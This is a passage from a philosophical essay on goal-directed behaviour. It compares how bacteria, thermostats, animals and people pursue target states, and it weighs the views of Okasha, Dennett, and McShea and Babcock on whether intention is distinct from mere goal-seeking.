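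Evolutionary biologists talk about what animals want without suggesting that the animals think it. A biologist may say that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she knows they will die and doesn't want to waste resources on them, meaning that selection favoured such behaviour. Okasha defends this way of talking as useful because it implies that an animal's traits work together for a single end, and usually they nearly do. They don't in an ant infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that has to get into a sheep. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat it. Asking what the ant wants would not produce a useful answer. But an observer looking for target states could take the ant off its blade and see whether it climbed another, without deciding whose end the climb served.

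When we say that a bacterium swims as if it wanted sugar, we are comparing its behaviour, under certain conditions, with that of something that did want sugar. This comparison can be wrong. *Portia* moves as if it had planned its route, but that should stop being true if an experimenter puts misleading horizontal lines in its way. The "as if" applies only to the wanting or the planning. The bacterium literally has a target state, because having one is just returning to the sugar in this way.

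Dennett rejects the contrast between really wanting something and behaving as if one wanted it. He thinks we should ask only whether it is useful to treat the plover as having beliefs and desires, for instance because doing so suggests new experiments. Okasha thinks Dennett may be right that there is no sharp line, but that there are still clear cases on either side. He adds that if an animal behaved in every respect as if it had intentions, no experiment could show whether it really had them. At the other extreme, the ethologist David McFarland argued that even human goals are a delusion, which natural selection has built into us.

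We can distinguish the woman from the thermostat without settling this. The friend's phone call is an experiment whose result anyone can see. Someone who agrees with Dennett can say that beliefs and desires help us predict a great deal about the woman, but almost nothing about the thermostat that we could not predict from its wiring.

### Is human intention a thing apart?

McShea and Babcock accept that people intend things, but deny that this separates human beings from everything else. Part of their case is that other animals have wants, which they think is obvious to anyone who has kept a pet. Even if they are right, there could still be a line between creatures with intentions, including some birds and mammals, and things without them, such as bacteria and thermostats.

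McShea and Babcock try to remove that line as well by applying their field theory to the brain. Suppose a man is walking to the post office with a letter. A neighbour stops him for a chat, and a dog chases him off the pavement, but each time his desire to post the letter brings him back to his route. They suggest that this desire is a physical field, perhaps a pattern of activity across many nerve cells. The field would surround the smaller mechanisms that control his thinking and movement, and outlast them. These mechanisms would literally be inside the field, as a bacterium is inside a chemical gradient. The man and the bacterium would then have the same basic structure, though the man's would be far more complex.

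They call this proposal speculative and say that nothing in neurobiology contradicts or supports it. They pursue it because researchers can use it to decide what to look for in the brain. This justifies investigating the idea but not yet believing it.

Even if neuroscientists found such a field, it would explain only part of what the man does. A lasting desire could explain why he returns to the route after the dog has gone, but not why he turns round when a passer-by tells him that the post office is shut, since nothing has then pushed him off course. McShea and Babcock use "wanting", "preferring" and "intending" more or less interchangeably, which makes the difference harder to see. Their pinecone example shows why the words should be kept distinct, because the man in the yard intends to do something that, taken by itself, he doesn't want to do.

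They also say that we can choose to describe a ball in a bowl as "wanting" to get to the bottom. They use the quotation marks to acknowledge the enormous difference in complexity, and they grant that such differences can amount to differences in quality. So their disagreement with someone who reserves "want" for creatures with minds is mostly about the word, since both can say that the ball considers no alternatives and makes no decisions.

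### One word for too many things

Someone could accept all this and still think it unwise to use one term for the ball, the bacterium, the firm and the woman. Suppose two people on the station stairs each hit a stranger. One is running for a train, and the other slips and flings out an arm to keep his balance. Both movements serve a target state, being on the train for her and being upright for him. If the injured strangers complain, this similarity is irrelevant. It matters that the runner could have slowed down when she saw the crowd, while the man who slipped could not have decided to keep his arm still.

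The objection is right about the stairs, and describing the two collisions only by their target states would leave out the most important fact. We can fix this by adding what we know about intention while keeping the shared term, which we need for cases that involve both chosen and unchosen targets. For example, a doctor might tell the dieter that he intends to weigh 105 kilograms but his body restores his weight to 120. She is comparing two states of the same variable, and she could not explain his difficulty without mentioning both.

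The same experiment can show which signal a thermostat follows and which signal a woman follows to find her train, although knowing how the thermostat works won't tell us how she finds her platform. If a lamp beside the thermostat warms it, the thermostat lets the room cool to 17 degrees. If the departure board says platform 4 when the 8.15 is standing at platform 2, the woman runs to platform 4. The thermostat will keep the room at 17 for as long as the lamp is on, whereas the woman will see that platform 4 is empty and ask someone where the train is.
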